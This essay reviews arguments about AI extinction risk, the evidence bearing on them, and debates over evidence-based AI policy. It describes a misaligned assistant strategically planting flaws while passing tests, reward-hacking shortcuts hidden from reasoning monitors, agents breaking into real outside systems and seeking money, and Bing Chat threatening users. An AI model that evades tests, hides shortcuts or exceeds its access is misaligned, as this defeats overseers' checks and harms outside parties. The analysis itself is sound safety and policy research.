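Testing works better if the assistant can't tell tests from real use. If a misaligned assistant also gains nothing by behaving well, it does best by planting a flaw in about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing the tests, and if it passes, it plants about ten flaws over the next 10,000 tasks. A pass would lower the probability of misalignment from 50% to about 27%, which is useful but still far above 1 in 20,000.

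During real use, an AI assistant may sometimes see an unmistakable sign that it is not being tested, such as an event too large for anyone to stage. If such signs are common enough, a misaligned assistant does best to behave well until it sees one, and adding more tests does not change this.

Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating these toy results as facts about reality, and they say the evidence that testing will eventually stop working is far from conclusive. They also argue against waiting for more evidence of such scheming before studying it, because it is unclear whether anyone would detect the scheming if it happened, and solutions may take time to develop.

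### What recent evidence bears on

Evidence from 2026 is much more relevant to some premises of the extinction argument than to others. One example concerns reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score through a shortcut its developers didn't intend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, separate from any production system, in which the training also put pressure on what the AI system wrote in its reasoning.

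*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results of training an AI system with pressure on its reasoning. Features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions, while words about shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning. The share of shortcuts the system took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without the pressure on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

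This result supports premise A1, that attempts to specify what people want will be imperfect. It is also an ordinary example of Goodhart's law, since mentions of shortcuts stopped being a good measure of shortcuts taken once training acted on those mentions. It also bears on how easily people would notice a problem, because anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts were declining. But the run did not involve dismantling an environment (A2) or human survival (A3).

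A September 2026 assessment by Anthropic covers four incidents that come closer to real harm. During cybersecurity exercises, the company's AI systems broke into real outside computer systems. The AI systems had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Anthropic found that they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and that they pursued the task recklessly.

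The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic reran the incident from various points with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, and the system stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the original run, it had also looked for money to pay for a phone number it needed. This is a very small example of the instrumental behaviour in A2, where a narrow task creates a reason to acquire resources.

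The incidents provide less evidence about A4, the premise that restrictions fail against a sufficiently powerful agent, because a human mistake had removed the main restriction in advance. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked. It also found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. One of the AI systems stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real, although it continued in most of the reruns.

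Neither case tests the whole argument, which requires all its premises to be true at once and concerns goals pursued to the extreme. Someone who thinks AI could never cause extinction might still expect imperfect training and reckless agents. Observations that both sides expect should change an estimate of extinction risk only a little, even if they change an estimate of A1 a lot.

El Louadi wrote in 2025 that measured rates of catastrophic failure had fallen by orders of magnitude each year, and treated AI systems' tendency to flatter users as a sign of deference rather than resource-seeking. A year later, Anthropic described harmful actions against real systems that were more severe than anything it had reported before. These actions weaken part of the sceptical case, but they were nowhere near lethal, so they don't contradict El Louadi's claim that nobody has observed lethal misalignment.

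The incidents also illustrate the problem with tests. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. A new monitor that reads the AI system's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the reasoning's claim that everything was simulated. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer systems about 30%. The newer systems did so only after writing, correctly, that the setting was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the improvement implies for real settings, and regards building tests that represent behaviour in use as an open research problem.

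### Objections to the inference

Few published works seem to respond to the paper directly, and most of the direct criticism is in comments under Kovařík's posts. The paper itself raises one of the best objections, which is that researchers might split the question into parts.

Kovařík's later work on testing is arguably an example. Its formal models contain no extinction and no environment to dismantle, yet they clarify when a passed test is informative. Splitting the extinction argument helps its critics more than its defenders, since refuting A1, A2 or A3 alone defeats it. A defender has to support every premise and then show that the results still hold when the parts interact. The objection shows that the inference to invisibility is not conclusive, but it doesn't provide a way to split the argument.

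Another objection concerns the choice of literal extinction as the outcome. Kovařík had defended this choice on the grounds that it made little difference to the analysis, but a second commenter disagreed, arguing that an AI system indifferent to people might keep them alive if it expected to meet another AI system that would give it something in return. A formal model of literal extinction would then have to include such bargains. The commenter suggested redefining extinction as an outcome in which people are powerless and their fate depends entirely on an AI system that cares about nothing they care about. If the commenter is right, the paper's list of conditions is incomplete, but the extra condition would make an adequate formal model even more complex, which would support the paper's conclusion.

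Progress in AI raises a newer objection. FS concerns what an outstanding team of experts could prove, and AI systems now prove theorems that such experts had failed to prove for decades. Formal models that were too hard to solve in 2024 may become solvable, so a claim about "existing scientific methods" from that year needs regular review.

However, a proof starts from definitions, so someone still has to supply a formal model that faithfully represents people, their wants and their surroundings. A flawless proof about the wrong model would not settle the question. An AI system might one day also help to write a faithful model. If it could describe what people care about well enough for that, developers could try to use the same description as a goal, and A1, the premise that such descriptions will be imperfect, would be in doubt.

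## Making policy when decisive evidence may come too late

Kovařík, van Merwijk and Mattsson recommend no policy in *Extinction Risks from AI*, and in posts Kovařík goes no further than hoping that the work will help with advocacy. Readers may still draw the obvious lesson that if the risk is real and science can't detect it, a government that waits for a demonstration will act too late or not at all. The debate over whether that is a good reason to regulate developed separately from the paper, much of it around a bill in California.

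### The case for a high bar

The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of large AI systems, and the companies supplying their computing power, to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive systems, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. Newsom also wrote that any California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but didn't specify how much evidence would be enough, and agreed that the state can't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied in a California State Senate press release that any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis was "patently absurd".

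Five days before the veto, 17 researchers set out the position more carefully in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argue that "highly committal" policy needs evidence that meets a high standard, because major legislation aimed at a poorly understood risk may do more harm than good. This is the core of evidence-based AI policy. They want researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds to that from older tools such as search engines. They apply the high standard only to such policy, and are keen to move ahead with transparency, incident reports and early-warning tests. They also suggest that a registry of capable AI systems might help.

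*Extinction Risks from AI* also gives this side an argument. If no formal model can show how extinction would come about, none can show that a given rule makes it less likely, so a government can't easily check whether its rule is working. A ban on large training runs, for example, might prevent a disaster, or it might push the work towards less careful developers.

### Can anyone put a number on it?

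Supporters of strict rules often argue that if experts put the chance of extinction at even a few per cent, some expense is justified. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reply that these numbers are guesses. They think a democratic state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a forecaster whose number leads to a costly rule owes the public an explanation of that number.

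A car insurer can explain its estimates by pointing to past accidents among similar drivers. Forecasters call such a set of past cases a reference class, and AI extinction doesn't have one. People have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but we can't use either to predict whether anyone will lose control of a superintelligent AI system.

A good theory can make up for missing data. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, and data from nuclear tests help researchers estimate how much dust would darken the sky. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI.

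Without decisive evidence, policymakers have to rely on judgement, and judgements vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, with a median of 3%. The median among expert forecasters was 0.38%. Participants had months and a financial incentive to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

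Mistakes about rare events barely affect a forecaster's track record, so a good record is little reason to trust someone's estimates of such events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F reports them exactly. G does the same, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, and so overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000.

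The two forecasts differ for only one event in 100, and for those events the expected difference in logarithmic score (a standard measure of accuracy) is at most around 0.01. Averaged over all events, F's advantage is around 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Luck makes individual scores vary, with a variance of about 0.1, so the noise in an average over N forecasts is about √(0.1/N). Getting the noise well below 0.0001 takes about 100 million forecasts.

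Narayanan and Kapoor also object that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on it without seeing their evidence. Governments don't worry much about alien invasions, and they can't act on every danger that someone can describe.

Defenders of forecasting reply that calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, only a vaguer one. Governments have to plan for nuclear escalation, which has almost no precedents either. Forecasts of one-off events can also be informative. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd put the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion.

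The Ukraine example shows less than it seems to, because the forecasters found out within months whether they were right, and nobody will ever collect on a forecast of extinction. The reply is more convincing about events that might precede a catastrophe. Suppose a sceptic puts extinction at one in a million and a worrier puts it at 10%. They also consider an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid, which the sceptic thinks 1% likely and the worrier 80%. The rules of probability limit how much such an attack could change their minds:

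P(extinction | attack) ≤ P(extinction) / P(attack)

The sceptic's estimate could rise a hundredfold, to one in 10,000, and the worrier's only to 12.5%. They would still disagree, but they would have identified in advance an event that could greatly change the sceptic's estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting AI milestones if the outcome is clear enough to check.

The alien comparison also overlooks that people can examine parts of the AI argument now. There is already evidence that attempts to specify goals go wrong (premise A1), whereas nobody has observed any part of an alien invasion. Governments can roughly rank speculative dangers by how much of the argument for each can be examined now, although a high ranking would justify further investigation well before it justified a ban.

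The theory that Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing is much the same as the missing formal model in *Extinction Risks from AI*. Its absence undermines both a confident estimate of 10% and a confident claim that the risk is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and a commenter under their essay asked how they could know this if the uncertainty is so great. For now, they advise governments to adopt policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The commenter agreed, but wanted those policies to also help if the risk is high.

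### The case against a high bar

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that evidence is indispensable. But they argue that the evidence available at any moment is skewed, so requiring a high standard of evidence leads policymakers to systematically neglect some risks.

Companies cause part of the skew in the evidence by choosing what to publish. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on the cause. Researchers add to the skew by studying what is easy to measure. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the disaster on its tenth launch. If a danger appears only at extreme levels of optimisation, a clean record at lower levels would be similarly weak reassurance.

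Casper and colleagues also compare the debate with earlier ones over tobacco and fossil fuels, where industries called for more research in order to delay regulation. A cancer doctor told the US Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later concluded that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues add that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* did not disclose the industry affiliations of five of its 17 authors. That is a reason to read the article more carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

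Newsom had asked for expert advice on AI in the month of the veto. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) discusses the same two industries, tobacco and oil, but cautions that AI companies do not necessarily share their motives. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, and oil companies had documented climate risks internally. In both cases someone had the evidence and withheld it, so disclosure rules could have helped. But disclosure can't produce evidence that nobody has, so these precedents are a better argument for reporting requirements than for bans.

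The California report also counts prediction as evidence, alongside observed harm. We can know that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode, but only because physicists have a well-tested theory of what would happen. The difficulty is that there is no comparable theory for extinction from AI.

### Rules that produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may build or deploy, from process regulation, which governs how they work. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues concede that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is not a reason to postpone process rules, because those rules help people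 understand the risk.

They list 15 goals of this kind:

- **Institutions and registration:** governments set up AI governance institutes, and developers register their most advanced systems.
- **Documents about each system:** developers record its intended behaviour, computing resources, security measures and shutdown procedures.
- **Risk assessment:** developers assess risks themselves, pay independent assessors to do the same, publish plans for reducing the risks, and monitor systems after release.
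- **Accountability:** the public gets redacted copies of the documents and regulators get full ones, courts can compare a developer's documents with those of its peers, and the law protects whistleblowers.
- **Tracing harm:** developers label AI-generated content and report serious incidents.

Without such rules, companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help the other side in court. If all developers have to produce the documents and outsiders can read them, careful developers can benefit from a good record.

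Casper and colleagues call the downside of process rules "practically negligible", at least for registration. This claim is harder to believe for independent assessments, which take time and expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that the major developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. Another objection is that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. They answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. Their position here is close to that of Bommasani and colleagues, who also asked for transparency and incident reports in 2024 but left the role of regulators largely open.

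The 15 goals could help test some premises of the extinction argument. Incident reports could reveal AI goals that went wrong (A1), systems that gathered resources without instructions to do so (A2), or restrictions that failed (A4). But no audit can test all the premises together, so a government that introduces reporting rules and then waits for proof of the whole argument may wait forever.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a failure to find risks doesn't mean the risks are low, particularly when testers have limited access or resources. By then, AI systems had also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

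The same report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems change quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait may leave society exposed. The group that wrote the report included people on several sides of this debate, among them Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor. The report doesn't recommend any particular policy.

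*Extinction Risks from AI* raises the possibility that decisive evidence will never come. This would be a worse dilemma than slow evidence, because a government that waited would gain nothing from the delay, whereas it would at least learn something by waiting for slow evidence.

### A hundred possible worlds

As a hypothetical example, suppose the risk is real in 10 of 100 possible worlds, and science detects a real risk 5% of the time. A government that waits for science to demonstrate the risk would act in time in 0.5 worlds on average and lose the other 9.5. A government that always imposes a strict rule would save all 10, but it would also bear the rule's burdens in the 90 worlds where there was nothing to prevent.

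A government has two more options. It could introduce reporting requirements everywhere and impose the strict rule only in worlds where science demonstrates the risk. Or it could agree in advance on a trigger, a warning sign well short of proof, and impose the strict rule when the sign appears. Suppose the strict rule costs 100 units in each world that adopts it, while reporting requirements cost 1 unit and raise the chance of detection from 5% to 30%. Suppose also that the warning sign appears in seven of the ten dangerous worlds, including the three where science finds proof, and in 18 of the 90 safe ones.

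| Policy | Dangerous worlds saved (of 10) | Safe worlds under the strict rule (of 90) | Total cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a demonstration | 0.5 | 0 | 50 |
| Reporting, then wait for a demonstration | 3 | 0 | 400 |
| Reporting and a trigger | 7 | 18 | 2,600 |
| Always impose the strict rule | 10 | 90 | 10,000 |

Reporting saves two and a half more worlds than waiting, at 140 units per extra world. The trigger saves four more, at 550 units each. Imposing the strict rule everywhere saves the last three, at about 2,470 units each.

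Even the last step is worth the money if extinction is bad enough, and most people would say it is. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation because a large enough loss can justify almost anything. They would particularly question the figure of ten dangerous worlds. Even if only one world in a million were dangerous, the same reasoning would favour strict rules for anyone who considered extinction bad enough.

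The table also assumes that the strict rule always works and never backfires. Suppose that it turns one safe world in nine into a deadly one, perhaps by driving development to places with no precautions. The rule would then save ten worlds and destroy ten if imposed everywhere, but save seven and destroy two if imposed only when the trigger is met. So besides saving money, cheap measures and triggers limit the damage from a rule that nobody could test beforehand.

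A trigger's usefulness depends on how well its warning sign distinguishes dangerous worlds from safe ones. In the example, the risk is real in 28% of the worlds with a warning and 4% of those without one. If the sign were equally common in dangerous and safe worlds, the government would in effect be choosing at random. Much of the 2026 evidence on reckless AI agents has this weakness.

Making the strict rule temporary only partly solves the problem. A government can learn how much of a burden the rule is and repeal it if the burden is too great. But if the risk is invisible, the government won't be able to tell the 18 false alarms from the seven real ones, and a rule that expires automatically after a year without signs of danger will expire in all 25 worlds.

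Triggers have a political advantage, since people who disagree about the odds of an event can still agree on what to do if it happens. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a "blueprint" for matching possible developments to responses. Someone would still have to decide whether a trigger condition had been met. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) found no established process for AI researchers to reach a consensus for policymakers. He proposed that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, develop one using lessons from the UN's climate panel.

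Companies already use triggers. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Many of these frameworks commit the company to extra precautions once its systems reach some level of capability. But Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone else to validate a developer's decision that a remaining risk is acceptable.

Developers have also acted on a warning without waiting for proof. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several released new AI systems with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the systems would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The developers could still release their systems, so the precaution burdened them less than a ban would have. It is harder to say which test could prompt similar precautions against extinction, because no single capability marks the point of danger.
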